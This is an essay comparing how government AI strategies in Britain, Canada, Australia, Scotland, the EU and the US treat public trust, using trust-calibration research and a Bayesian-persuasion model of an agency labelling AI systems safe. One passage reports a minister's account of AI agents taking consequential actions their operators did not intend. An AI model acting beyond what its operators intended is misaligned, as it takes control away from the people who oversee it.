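# Calibrated public trust and promotional confidence-building in government AI strategy

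## What is calibrated trust, and how does it differ from public confidence?

Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with the evidence that a person, an institution or a machine deserves it. Public confidence is a favourable attitude, usually measured by polls, that people can hold whether or not it is deserved. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four "guardrails" for artificial intelligence (AI). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists among them that "governments and the public are told about the risks" and that "the public can be confident AI is a force for good, not harm". Whether a government can pursue both aims depends on what it does when the news about the risks is bad.

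### Trust, trustworthiness and confidence

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on someone or something whose failure could harm them. Trustworthiness is the other party's competence, honesty and reliability, which would make that trust deserved. Either can exist without the other, since clients may trust a swindler or doubt an honest builder.

*Data-driven research and healthcare*, a paper on public trust and health data in Britain's National Health Service, uses "confidence" to mean only the reasonable expectation that someone will do something, while "trust" adds a belief in their good will or commitment. The public confidence that pollsters track and ministers hope to raise is broader and covers any favourable attitude, deserved or not. Promotional confidence-building is communication that aims to raise this attitude whatever the evidence shows, usually so that more people will use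 the product or service.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that raising trust is the wrong goal. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at a TEDx event in Parliament, O'Neill pointed to the people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and gave him their savings. O'Neill's alternative was "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". In *How to trust intelligently*, O'Neill (2013) argued that trust is well placed in matters where the other party is reliable, competent and honest. A pharmacist may deserve trust about doses but not about mortgages, so a question about whether people trust pharmacists needs to specify what the pharmacists are trusted to do.

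The Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* observes that trust is valuable to the people who place it only if they place it well, although misplaced trust can be quite valuable to those who set out to deceive them. It adds that nobody can obtain trust directly, because the other party decides whether to give it. An institution that wants trust can improve its own conduct and let people see the evidence. Its only other option is persuasion, which works equally well for institutions that don't deserve trust.

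A government could justify trying to raise trust in AI if people trust it too little, and O'Neill's argument allows for this. But the government would need to measure both how much people trust AI and how much trust the technology deserves, and a confidence poll measures only how much people trust it. A finding that 40 per cent of a population trusts AI could reflect dangerous credulity, needless fear or good judgement.

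People whose trust is well calibrated can still be let down. In a 2002 Reith lecture, reproduced by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill pointed out that people need trust because all guarantees are incomplete. If they had proof, they would not need to trust. Someone who relies on a surgeon with an excellent record and suffers a rare complication has been unlucky, but was not mistaken to trust the surgeon.

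### Calibration, resolution and specificity

O'Neill's test gives no scale for how badly trust is misplaced, but engineers who study the operators of automated machinery have one. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or mechanical, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They acknowledged that the most widely used definition makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable, but they separated attitude from behaviour because reliance has causes other than trust. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, while an office worker may distrust a chatbot but use it daily because the employer insists. The number of people who use a technology is therefore a poor measure of how many trust it.

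Lee and See then described three ways in which trust can match or fail to match its object.

*Calibration* is how closely a person's trust matches what a system can do. Suppose that a translation app gets a certain share of sentences right. A user's trust is calibrated if they expect the app to get that share right. A user who expects a larger share overtrusts the app, and one who expects a smaller share undertrusts it (Lee and See call this "distrust").

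*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose three translation apps are right 55, 75 and 95 per cent of the time, and a user expects 75 per cent from each. The user's trust matches the apps' accuracy on average, but the user overtrusts the worst app by 20 points, undertrusts the best by 20, and has no reason to pick one over another. Averages can completely hide poor resolution, so national figures on "trust in AI", a label that covers spam filters, chatbots and weapons, should be read with care.

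*Specificity* is whether people trust the right part of a system at the right time. Functional specificity means trusting the app with menus but not contracts. Temporal specificity means revising that judgement when the app's performance changes, for instance after an update.

A driver can overtrust a satnav by following it past a "road closed" sign into a flooded lane, or undertrust it by ignoring its accurate traffic warnings and sitting in the same jam every morning. Lee and See's examples come from workplaces. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. Engineers call the behaviour that results from overtrust misuse, and the behaviour that results from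 undertrust disuse.

Evidence in Lee and See's review counts against reading a high level of trust as a sign of poor judgement, or a low level as a sign of good judgement. They cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures under one condition, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. This surprising result came from a single condition and proves little by itself. But Lee and See also cite studies in which people with a strong general tendency to trust were no more gullible than others, and were better at predicting other people's trustworthiness.

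Lee and See distinguished three kinds of evidence on which trust should be based: performance (what the system does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its method suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as they intended). They found that trust based on only one kind can be fragile, and that drawing on several makes it sturdier. The assurance that AI is "a force for good" concerns purpose and gives no information about how often a given system fails.

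This framework was developed around pilots, sailors and plant operators, who watch a machine at work and can take back control. By contrast, "The general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI," according to *The Sanction of Authority* (2021). Chatbots have since made many people users, but the description still fits someone whose job application or benefit claim is scored by an algorithm. That person does not see the system's error rates and cannot switch to a rival product, so public distrust puts no market pressure on developers to improve. *The Sanction of Authority* concludes that public trust in AI has to rest on regulation, backed by documentation that outsiders can audit. If so, asking whether people trust "AI" does not distinguish between the different things they might be trusting.

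### The system, the regulator and the government as a source

At least three objects of trust need separating, because different evidence bears on each.

| Object of trust | What people rely on it for | What would justify relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Doing its task correctly and safely | Test results, error rates, records of incidents |
| The body that regulates it | Finding faults and forcing repairs | Legal powers, expertise, independence, past enforcement |
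| The government as a source of information | Telling people what it knows, including what is unwelcome | Its past statements, set against what later emerged |

A patient can consistently trust an AI system that reads her chest X-rays, doubt its regulator, and discount what ministers say about medical AI. She may have good reason to trust the system because her hospital published a trial in which it missed few tumours. She may have equally good reason to doubt the regulator if it approved the version in the trial but has no staff to examine the updates. And she may discount what ministers say if she has noticed that they announce successes and never failures.

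Trust in a government and trust in an AI system can move in opposite directions. When a government reports candidly that a system is dangerous, people who trust the government as a source will therefore trust the system less. If the candour also raises trust in the government, a survey that averages the two attitudes into one score may show no change, although people have responded sensibly to both the warning and the candour.

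Some surveys measure trust in government separately from trust in AI technology, with mixed success. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) does this, but its score for government averages three answers: how far respondents trust governments as one of the "parts" of AI systems, whether they agree that governments have the power to enforce rules on AI development effectively, and whether they think governments have the power to regulate it. Two of the three answers concern power and none concerns whether the government tells the truth about AI, so a respondent who thinks the state is strong but dishonest could score quite high.

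Researchers also disagree about how trust in one thing affects trust in another. *Conditional Values* (2026) describes a common assumption, the "trust-transfer" model, that people who trust institutions are more likely to trust AI. It contrasts this with Molina and Sundar's 2024 finding that distrust of humans can, under some conditions, increase trust in AI. Someone who expects officials to be biased may prefer a machine. This is awkward for a government, because rising trust in AI could then be a symptom of falling trust in the state.

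Ordinary people may not draw these distinctions at all. King's College London's *Measuring trust in social surveys* raises the question of how far respondents can tell apart the institutions that pollsters ask about. Hawkins (2024) went further in *Tangled Webs of Trust*, after studying public trust in the regulation of fracking, and found that trust in the individuals who represent an institution cannot be separated from trust in the institution or the political system around it.

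British survey data suggest that people's trust can depend heavily on who employs a scientist but very little on which subject the government is discussing. In July 2002 the polling firm MORI interviewed 1,547 adults for the University of East Anglia about five subjects, including climate change, radioactive waste and genetically modified (GM) food, with about 300 people answering the detailed questions on each. According to Ipsos' *Trust In The Government Low*, 67 per cent trusted university scientists on GM food, but only 37 per cent trusted scientists who worked for the government. The share who trusted the government itself to tell the truth barely varied by subject, at 31 per cent on GM food, 32 per cent on climate change and 35 per cent on radioactive waste. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003), in *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation*, called the similarity across all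 five cases surprising. The survey does not show whether the government deserved about the same trust on every subject or the public failed to distinguish between subjects, which Lee and See would call low functional specificity.

Hawkins's finding may well be right about how people come to trust, but evidence about an AI system is not evidence about a minister. If people do let their judgement of one affect their judgement of the other, a government that oversells a system also risks its regulator's reputation.

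A regulator can also earn trust from people who know little about its work. *Britain's Occupational Safety Agency Trusted as Risk Regulator* (EHS Today, 2003) reported a study of the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain. Trust in it appeared high relative to other regulators, although few people understood its core functions. People saw it as independent of vested interests and as raising awareness of safety problems "rather than denying or attempting to explain them away". These indirect signs of trustworthiness can mislead, but someone who cannot audit a regulator can reasonably consider whether it ever discloses inconvenient facts.

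### Critical trust

Poortinga and Pidgeon found two dimensions in their respondents' trust, whereas the discussion so far has treated trust as a single quantity that can be too high or too low. They applied principal-component analysis, which finds answers that tend to move together, to the 2002 survey's questions about the government's handling of risk. The first dimension, *general trust*, covered competence, care, fairness and openness. The second, *scepticism*, concerned how governments make and carry out policy. Taylor-Gooby, in *Social Divisions of Trust*, lists the statements behind the scepticism dimension: that the government "distorts facts in its favour", that it "is too influenced by industry" and that it "changes policies without good reasons".

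If the two scales are independent, a person can score high on both. Combining high and low scores on each scale gives four types, which range from full trust to deep distrust.

| | Low scepticism | High scepticism |
|---|---|---|
| **High general trust** | Full trust: relies on the institution and accepts its account | Critical trust: relies on the institution and questions its account |
| **Low general trust** | Doubts the institution's competence or care, without suspecting it of twisting the facts | Deep distrust: expects neither competence nor honesty |

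Pidgeon, Poortinga and Walls (2007), in *Scepticism, reliance and risk managing institutions*, developed the term "critical trust" for reliance combined with scepticism. An airline passenger who boards the plane but wants accident investigators to publish their reports has this attitude. Poortinga and Pidgeon argued that in many situations a society may work better with critical but involved citizens than with fully trusting ones. Scepticism can support calibration because sceptics ask for the evidence it requires, but critical trust is not the same as calibrated trust. A citizen can be critical of an institution that deserves full trust, or rely with misgivings on one that deserves none.

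In 2002, the British public's ratings of general trust in the government were below the midpoint of the scale on all five subjects, while scepticism was relatively high. This combination places the average respondent in deep distrust rather than critical trust. Yet 80 per cent of the same respondents agreed that science "makes a good contribution to society".

Taylor-Gooby found a complication in a 2003 follow-up survey on GM food. Among middle-class respondents and those with degrees, scepticism went with lower trust. Among working-class and less educated respondents, it went with higher trust, though the relation was weaker. (Standard principal-component analysis makes its dimensions uncorrelated across a whole sample, but groups within the sample can still show opposite patterns.) Taylor-Gooby's explanation draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's work on people who can neither leave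 a service nor make themselves heard in it. People who feel able to challenge officials want their doubts answered before they trust them, while people who don't feel able to may have the same doubts but keep relying on officials because they see no alternative.

People who could have refused to rely on an AI system and people who could not can give the same answers on a questionnaire, since both report relying on it while being sceptical of it. Only those who could have refused have placed their trust in it, as O'Neill uses the term. When people are subject to a system they did not choose and cannot avoid, reliance without the option to refuse may be more common, and a government that counted their answers as confidence would be misreading resignation.

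## What do government AI strategies want public trust for?

Governments mostly want public trust in AI so that people and businesses will use it. Their strategies seldom define trust, and are far more likely to include measures of use than assessments of whether AI deserves trust. Four questions help to compare them. Is the government trying to change public attitudes or the AI systems themselves? Does it value trust for itself or as a means to adoption? What indicator would show success? And what has it said it will do if the evidence about AI turns out to be bad?

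British ministers commissioned Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which makes 50 recommendations. The department's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025) accepted nearly all of them on the day the plan was published, and its *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) describes the government's progress. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) has the slogan "AI for All". The Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025) and the Scottish Government's *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2031* come from the same period. A European white paper from 2020 and the American plan of 2025 offer contrasts.

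### Trusted or trustworthy

The strategies use both "trusted", which describes the public's attitude, and "trustworthy", which describes the systems themselves, often without distinguishing the two. Clifford wanted the state to "foster public trust in the technology" and also called for the adoption of "high-performing, trustworthy AI at scale".

A year later the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described "safe and trusted AI" as "a precondition for growth". Liz Kendall, the Secretary of State who introduced the progress report, wrote that Britain would succeed only "if people have the confidence this technology is safe" and if the government supported them through the changes. Kendall then named two things the government had done for these reasons: it had set up a unit to study AI's effects on jobs, and it had expanded a programme of AI courses. Both may well help people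 through the changes, but neither gives them evidence that AI is safe. (The safety testing comes in a later chapter.)

Canada comes closest to defining trust. Its government wants Canadians to "trust in its promise", meaning trust that they will share in AI's benefits and that the people who build and govern it will respect shared values. In Lee and See's terms, this is mostly trust in AI's purpose rather than its performance. Elsewhere it calls safety "the most fundamental form of trust", which treats a property of systems as if it were an attitude. The Government of Canada's *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* asks Canadians to "trust that strong protections are in place", which is trust in regulators and the law rather than in AI.

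Scottish ministers list "widespread literacy, trust and confidence in engaging with AI" among the outcomes they want by 2031, which treats a public attitude as an achievement in itself. But the Scottish Government also wants "informed citizens" who know where public services use AI, how it may influence decisions, and what it "can and cannot do". This aim is the closest in these strategies to calibrated trust, because someone who knows what AI cannot do has grounds for refusing it. The two outcomes are compatible only if the systems turn out to be good, since better-informed Scots should become less confident in poor ones.

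Australia's new AI Safety Institute will monitor and test AI and advise ministers and regulators on the risks. The government also expects it to work transparently and rigorously, "reinforcing public confidence in both AI technology and the institutions" that govern it. Rigorous testing should reinforce confidence in the institutions whatever the results, but should reinforce confidence in the technology only when it passes.

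### Trust as a route to adoption

Of these governments, Canada's gives the fullest explanation of why it wants public trust. It argues that Canadians will benefit from AI by using it, and that "to use it, they need to trust it". It says trust "makes adoption possible" and calls trust the strategy's "north star".

The argument lacks a step, since using AI brings benefits only if the AI works. A clinic that trusts and uses a faulty diagnostic tool is worse off than one that never used it. Canada's plans for new privacy and online safety laws, and for testing AI models, are meant to supply that step. Without it, the argument would justify a persuasion campaign just as well as a safety test, because either could lead people to use AI.

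The other governments give similar reasons. Australia's government says the country cannot seize AI's opportunities "if people do not trust it". In the UK, Clifford's 29th recommendation was to support AI assurance, meaning independent checks on AI systems, "to increase trust and adoption". In its response to Clifford, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it expected the right regulation to "drive AI trust and adoption across the economy".

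Whether trust leads to adoption is a separate, empirical question, but some of Canada's own figures fit poorly with its diagnosis. The government calls low trust and low literacy "the binding constraints" on the use of AI. It also cites a Statistics Canada finding that 78 per cent of firms that have not adopted AI do not see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide. The government describes this as "a translation problem", not "resistance". If so, much of the gap in business use has little to do with distrust, and more trust would not close that part of it.

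These documents sometimes treat public trust as a reason for government restraint rather than a means to adoption. Clifford says officials should weigh public trust alongside privacy, ethics and national security when choosing which public datasets to open to AI developers. The Scottish Government argues for adopting AI in public services "carefully and transparently so that we maintain public trust". In both cases, trust is something the government already has and could lose. Australia's ministers also want to reduce AI's harms for the sake of "upholding Australians' rights", which would be a reason to reduce them even if doing so made nobody more willing to use AI.

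The link between trust and adoption predates the current strategies. In its February 2020 white paper on AI, the European Commission argued that a lack of trust was holding back the uptake of AI. It proposed an "ecosystem of trust", its name for a legal framework with binding requirements for high-risk systems, which became the basis of the EU's AI Act. The Commission wanted trust for much the same reason as Canada does, but it proposed to gain it through these legal requirements.

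The White House wants AI adoption at least as much as the other governments do, but *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, puts much less emphasis on public trust as a way to achieve it. The plan is organised around innovation, infrastructure and international leadership, with the aim of winning a race against other countries. It lists public distrust, along with complex regulation and unclear standards, among several reasons why sectors such as health care have been slow to adopt AI. Its calls for trustworthy AI are chiefly calls for systems free of ideological bias.

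### What governments would count as success

Canada's AI strategy sets a target for adoption but none for trust, although its opening diagnosis cites a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems. The government wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034. Its list of outcomes also includes up to 250,000 new jobs and a 3 per cent increase in GDP.

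The adoption figure will not show whether trust has risen. Canada is putting $500 million into a regional programme to speed up AI adoption and commercialisation, and its state-owned business bank is offering another $500 million to help smaller firms pay for AI tools. This money could help raise adoption to 60 per cent without anybody trusting AI more.

British ministers measure progress by counting completed actions, and by January 2026 they had met 38 of the 50 in Clifford's plan. They also reported over a million AI courses delivered and 2.4 million chest X-rays read with AI's help, a third of the National Health Service's total. The X-ray figure shows how much the health service relies on AI, but a patient deciding whether to trust a result would need to know how many tumours the software misses and how many it reports that aren't there. The plan contains one figure of this kind, from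 a pilot with teachers in which a marking tool was 92 per cent accurate on literacy work by eight- and nine-year-olds, provided it could draw on properly coded educational material. A teacher could use that figure to decide how much checking to do, because it covers one task under one condition.

Clifford also wanted every regulator to publish an annual account of how it had enabled innovation and growth through AI. He suggested metrics such as how long the regulator took to publish guidance and make licensing decisions, and what resources it gave to AI work. None of these measures whether the regulator missed a dangerous product.

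The Australian Government plans to monitor adoption, skills and "responsible AI practices". The last of these concerns how organisations behave, so it is relevant to whether they deserve trust. Ministers add that success depends on how widely Australians share the benefits and how well the law protects workplace rights. The plan also presents gains in confidence as a success, alongside gains in skill. Participants in a training scheme for charities and other non-profit organisations recorded average rises of 70 per cent in confidence and 30 per cent in skills. The two scales may not be comparable, but if confidence did grow more than twice as fast as skill, some participants could have left more overconfident than they arrived.

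Scottish ministers expect to achieve their purpose "if we increase outputs and activity" in each of eight areas, from users to semiconductors. But by their definition, a firm can adopt AI successfully without building it into everything it does, so long as its leaders have thought through what AI means for their data, operations and staff. A company that examined an AI product and found little use for it might therefore count as a success in Scotland, while under Canada's target it would count as a business that still has to be persuaded to adopt AI.

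The lack of a target for trust is not obviously a fault. A ministerial promise to raise a poll rating would give officials a reason to focus on the rating itself, which O'Neill warned against. But none of the indicators these governments name compares what people expect of a system with what it does.

### If the evidence turns out bad

Clifford planned for setbacks, but mainly for regulators being too cautious. If evidence showed that they lacked the incentive to promote innovation, he wrote, the government should consider "more radical changes". His example was a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could issue trial licences overriding sector rules and take on liability for the risks. He said less about what to do if AI was failing. He recommended that departments evaluate their AI pilots robustly, publish the results and expand the successful ones, which implies dropping the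 rest.

In its response the government promised to consult on a law to protect the country from "the critical risks" of the most powerful future models. It also said it intended to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in statute. A year later the progress report described new money, staff and research at the institute, which had been renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), but mentioned neither the consultation nor the statute. AISI had by then tested 30 advanced models, but the report did not describe what the government would do if a model did badly.

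Australia's plan is more specific. Its safety institute will pass what it learns to ministers and regulators so that they can act quickly, the government will introduce "targeted laws where needed", and a major AI incident would come under the national framework for managing crises. The plan is vaguer about what the public would be told. The institute will share its monitoring of harms "across government" and publish safety research "to inform industry and academia".

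Canada comes closer to a commitment to publish unwelcome results. It promises "transparent evaluations of AI models" by its own safety institute, along with monitoring and reporting of AI incidents, and it will keep the strategy under review. The Scottish Government likewise promises to report regularly on progress and learn lessons, and it will update its action plan in 2027 and 2029. An Expert Advisory Board will evaluate AI Scotland, the programme that delivers the strategy. According to the Scottish Government, the board will include AI champions, business leaders and technical experts who can help Scotland "fully" realise AI's opportunities. These members may be excellent judges of whether the programme is working, but it is less clear that they would readily advise slowing it down.

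The European Commission gave the plainest answer in 2020, when it proposed requiring high-risk AI systems to pass an assessment before going on sale and developers to fix any that failed. The American plan calls for the government to evaluate advanced models for national security risks and to add AI to its procedures for responding to cyber incidents.

A bad result could change policy as well as what happens to one product. Britain wants to be "the fastest adopting AI country in the G7", and Canada has its 60 per cent goal. Neither government has said what evidence would lead it to lower or delay its goal.

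| Strategy | Attitude or property? | What is trust for? | Indicator | If the evidence is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, plan (2025) | Both: "foster public trust"; "trustworthy AI" | Adoption; also a limit on the use of public data | Regulators' reports on innovation | Expand only successful pilots; consider overriding regulators who hold back innovation |
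| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, response (2025) | Mainly attitude: "AI trust and adoption" | Adoption | Delivery dates for each action | No contingency; promises to consult on a law for the most powerful models |
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, progress report (2026) | Mainly attitude: "confidence this technology is safe" | "A precondition for growth" | Actions completed (38 of 50) | Testing continues; no stated consequence |
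| Government of Canada (2026) | Both: "trust in its promise"; "trustworthy AI products" | "Trust makes adoption possible" | Business adoption: 12% to 60% by 2034 | Publish evaluations; review the strategy |
| Australian Government (2025) | Both: "trust and confidence"; systems that are "transparent, fair, and accountable" | Economic opportunity; also rights | Adoption, skills and responsible practices | Regulatory action, "targeted laws" and a crisis framework |
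| Scottish Government (2026–2031) | Both: "trust and confidence"; services that are "transparent, fair and accountable" | Access to AI and better public services | Written outcomes and progress reports | Learn lessons; update the action plan in 2027 and 2029 |
| European Commission, white paper (2020) | Mainly property: an "ecosystem of trust" built from legal requirements | Uptake; also rights | Assessment of high-risk systems | Developers must correct systems that fail |
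| White House, action plan (2025) | Mainly property: reliable and unbiased systems | Adoption and national advantage | None for public trust | Evaluate models; prepare for incidents |

### The case against the adoption framing

O'Neill's objection to campaigns for more trust predates all the recent strategies but applies directly to them. A government that bases its target for public trust on the level of adoption it wants has decided how much people should trust AI before looking at how good AI is. On O'Neill's view, the government should first find out which systems are reliable and for what, then help people see the evidence, and accept whatever level of use results.

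Treating trust as a means to adoption also makes distrust look like an obstacle. Half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, according to figures in Canada's strategy. The government justifies its "AI missions", a programme of high-profile projects that begins with $200 million for health, partly by arguing that they will lead Canadians to see AI as "a tool improving their lives, not an abstraction or threat". If a project shortened hospital queues, people would have good reason to trust the software that did it, but not to stop worrying about what more powerful systems might do. Someone who stopped worrying for that reason would be showing the low functional specificity that Lee and See described.

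Scotland's promise to consult people has a related weakness. By March 2027 the Scottish Government will start a national exercise to hear people's worries about AI and find "solutions that ensure public trust and confidence". Ministers have settled the outcome before the exercise starts. Some participants might conclude that the state should not use AI for a particular purpose, and that they are right to distrust that use. The government could accept this conclusion as a solution, but its wording leaves little room for it. The wording is odder still because ministers accept in their foreword that people are "rightly concerned" about transparency, fairness and jobs.

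Another complaint is about the choice of evidence. Canada's strategy describes an AI system in a Toronto hospital that watches for signs that patients are getting worse. After staff switched it on, unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26 per cent. This is strong evidence from a published study, but every AI product that the government describes at any length is a success. It discusses harms such as deepfakes and biased algorithms only in general terms, without naming a product that failed. Readers can't tell from these examples how often such projects disappoint, and those who notice the selection may discount even the hospital's result.

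Critics can also point to how governments allocate funding. Canada's safety institute is to get $50 million, a tenth of what the government will spend on the regional adoption programme alone. The British government has set aside £11 million for innovation in AI assurance. It is considering using some of this to support centres meant to spread AI, in order "to drive AI adoption". An assurance firm that depends on an adoption programme for funding may find it harder to report that a product should not be adopted.

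### The governments' reply

The same plans that mention public confidence also fund or propose work that could justify it. Britain gave AISI £240 million in its 2025 spending review and is backing a new centre for AI measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. Canada plans new privacy and online safety laws and a certification scheme to help buyers identify trustworthy products. Australia is setting up its safety institute, reforming its privacy law and criminalising sexual deepfakes made without consent. Scotland will introduce a framework for the safe use of AI in health and social care, and the Scottish Government expects a separate ethical framework for public bodies to "provide ethical assurance and help build public trust".

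Governments seem to want more than a favourable attitude to AI, since advertising would be a cheaper way to get one than most of these measures. Clifford asked for tools that "assess whether AI systems perform as claimed and work as intended", which are useful only if some systems can fail. Canada's certification scheme is likewise useful only if it refuses some applicants. Canada's literacy programme is supposed to teach people to spot bias, misinformation and unsafe uses so that they can "decide for themselves" where AI belongs in their lives, and some will presumably decide against it.

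A government that wants public trust for economic reasons may still take safety seriously. An airline wants passengers to trust it so that it can sell tickets, and it maintains its engines partly for that reason. The Canadian government similarly argues that trust is "not a brake on innovation", since people will not adopt technologies they think are dangerous. A minister who believes this has a reason to fund safety work even if he cares only about growth, and the work may be more likely to survive a change of government because it has an economic case behind it. Spending less on safety than on adoption is also weaker evidence of neglect than it seems. Testing a few dozen advanced models costs much less than helping thousands of small firms buy software, and a privacy law can protect millions of people at very little cost to the treasury.

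This is a good defence of the spending, and it makes it hard to call any of these strategies purely promotional, but it is a weaker defence of the wording. Airlines maintain their engines under regulators who can ground a fleet and who are not judged by ticket sales. By contrast, Clifford would have regulators report each year on how much innovation they had enabled, and Australia expects the body that looks for AI's dangers to reinforce confidence in AI. That body can do so honestly while its test results are good. If its tests showed that a widely used system was unsafe, it would have to choose between the two duties, and the Australian plan does not specify which should come first.

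## When does raising confidence conflict with honesty about risk?

Honest information about a technology raises people's confidence in it if they overestimate its risks, and lowers their confidence if they underestimate them. Suppose a hospital's scan-reading software misses 2 per cent of tumours. When the hospital publishes this figure, patients who feared the software missed 10 per cent will think better of it, and patients who assumed it missed none will think worse of it. If the hospital is honest with both groups, it can't promise to raise the confidence of both.

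Sometimes nobody knows how large a risk is. On 30 November 2026 Burnham read MPs part of a letter from AISI about companies that are using AI to build their next AI models. AISI had told him that how far this would go was "highly uncertain", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, which the MP Liam Byrne (2026) published the same day. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Rough (2026) reports continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A minister who says that AI is safe while such questions are open may turn out to be right, but he does not know it when he speaks. Saying honestly that nobody knows will reassure only people who had assumed the worst.

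In September 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that seizing AI's opportunities "requires confidence in and understanding of the technology itself". His statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), also described incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend. AISI itself had reported some of these incidents. Anyone who learned of them from the statement understood AI better, but might reasonably have had less confidence in it.

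The same person can overtrust one AI system and undertrust another, so a general campaign to raise confidence in AI may correct the undertrust while making the overtrust worse.

### A model of persuasion

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a persuader can often change the behaviour of a perfectly rational person who knows what the persuader is doing. Its example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible, but the same numbers apply to a government agency that wants people to use as many AI systems as possible.

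In a hypothetical set of 100 AI systems, 30 are safe and 70 are not. The public knows these proportions but can't tell which systems are which. People will use a system if they think it is at least 50 per cent likely to be safe, which is a sensible threshold if using an unsafe system harms them as much as missing out on a safe one. The agency can test the systems.

If the agency says nothing, people think each system has a 30 per cent chance of being safe and use none of them. If it reports honestly on each one, people use only the 30 safe systems.

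The agency can get people to use more systems by following a rule that is only partly honest. Under this rule, the agency labels all 30 safe systems "safe", along with 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. People who know the rule can work out that a system with this label has exactly a 50 per cent chance of being safe, so they use all 60, including the 30 unsafe ones.

If the agency called one more unsafe system safe, the chance that a system it called safe was safe would fall to 30 in 61, just under the threshold, and people would stop using any of them. Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that no other way of communicating would serve the persuader better, so no slogan or selective release of data could get a rational public to use more than 60 systems.

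In general, suppose people think a system has a probability *p* of being safe but will use it only if that probability is at least *t*, where *p* is lower than *t*. The agency can then call a share *p*(1 − *t*) / [*t*(1 − *p*)] of the unsafe systems "safe", and people will use a share *p*/*t* of all systems. The higher *t* is, the fewer unsafe systems the agency can call safe. If the public in the example insisted on a 75 per cent chance, it would use 40 systems, 10 of them unsafe. If it insisted on 90 per cent, it would use about 33, about 3 of them unsafe.

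When the public already trusts AI, by contrast, an agency that wants people to use AI does best to keep quiet. If 60 of the 100 systems were safe, people with a threshold of 50 per cent would use all 100 without hearing anything from the agency. An honest report would cut use to the 60 safe ones.

The agency could get these results without lying. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor must report every finding truthfully, but gains an advantage by choosing what to investigate. An AI agency could likewise choose a test that every safe system and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones pass, then publish every result accurately. A reviewer would find no errors in its statements and would have to ask how many unsafe systems the test could catch.

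### When nothing binds the agency

The partly honest rule works only if the agency has to stick to it. When a system is one of the 40 condemned under the rule, the agency must say so, although it would rather not. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to settings where law or custom imposes a similar commitment. American prosecutors have to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and the major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone.

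Without such a constraint, the agency's statements are what economists call cheap talk, meaning that it can make them freely whether or not they are true. The standard model is in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). If people believed the agency when it called a system "safe", it would say this about all 100 systems, because each time it did so people would use one more. But a label that every system gets carries no information. A labelled system still has a 30 per cent chance of being safe, so nobody uses any of them.

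*Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) compares these regimes for the prosecutor and the judge. The prosecutor wins convictions in none of the cases by talk alone, in 30 per cent by providing full information, and in 60 per cent if he can commit to the partly honest rule. The same comparison for the 100 AI systems gives the following results.

| What the agency does | Systems people use | Unsafe systems among them | Safe systems left unused | Right decisions |
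|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Reports honestly | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Promotes under a binding rule | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Promotes with nothing to bind it | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

The last column counts a decision as right when people use a safe system or leave an unsafe one alone. Promotion under a binding rule produces twice as much use as honesty, but people make no more right decisions than if the agency had said nothing. They use 30 more safe systems and 30 more unsafe ones, and by their own valuation the two cancel out. In Lee and See's terms, their trust is perfectly calibrated, since they expect half of the approved systems to be safe and half are, but it lacks resolution because it doesn't distinguish the safe ones from the unsafe ones.

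A poll of average confidence would give the same result for all four rows. Under honest reporting, people are certain that 30 systems are safe and certain that 70 are not, so their average confidence is 30 per cent. Under the partly honest rule, they give 60 systems a 50 per cent chance of being safe and 40 systems no chance, which also averages 30 per cent. The averages must match in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, because rational people who start with the right estimate can't expect evidence to raise or lower it on average. A government that expects honesty to raise average confidence is therefore assuming that the public is currently too pessimistic, which may be true but needs evidence.

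Unbound promotion achieves less than honesty, but an agency that wants more use can't just decide to be honest and expect people to listen. A promotional agency would also say "safe" about the 30 safe systems, so people can't tell an honest agency from a promotional one. To make the agency credible, the government has to bind it or change what it wants. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, notes that when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, complete honesty is a stable outcome even without enforcement. An agency that wants people to use only safe systems gains nothing by misleading them. This gives the Australian government a practical reason to worry about asking its safety institute to reinforce confidence in AI. If people thought the institute wanted them to use AI whatever the tests showed, they would have reason to discount its good results too.

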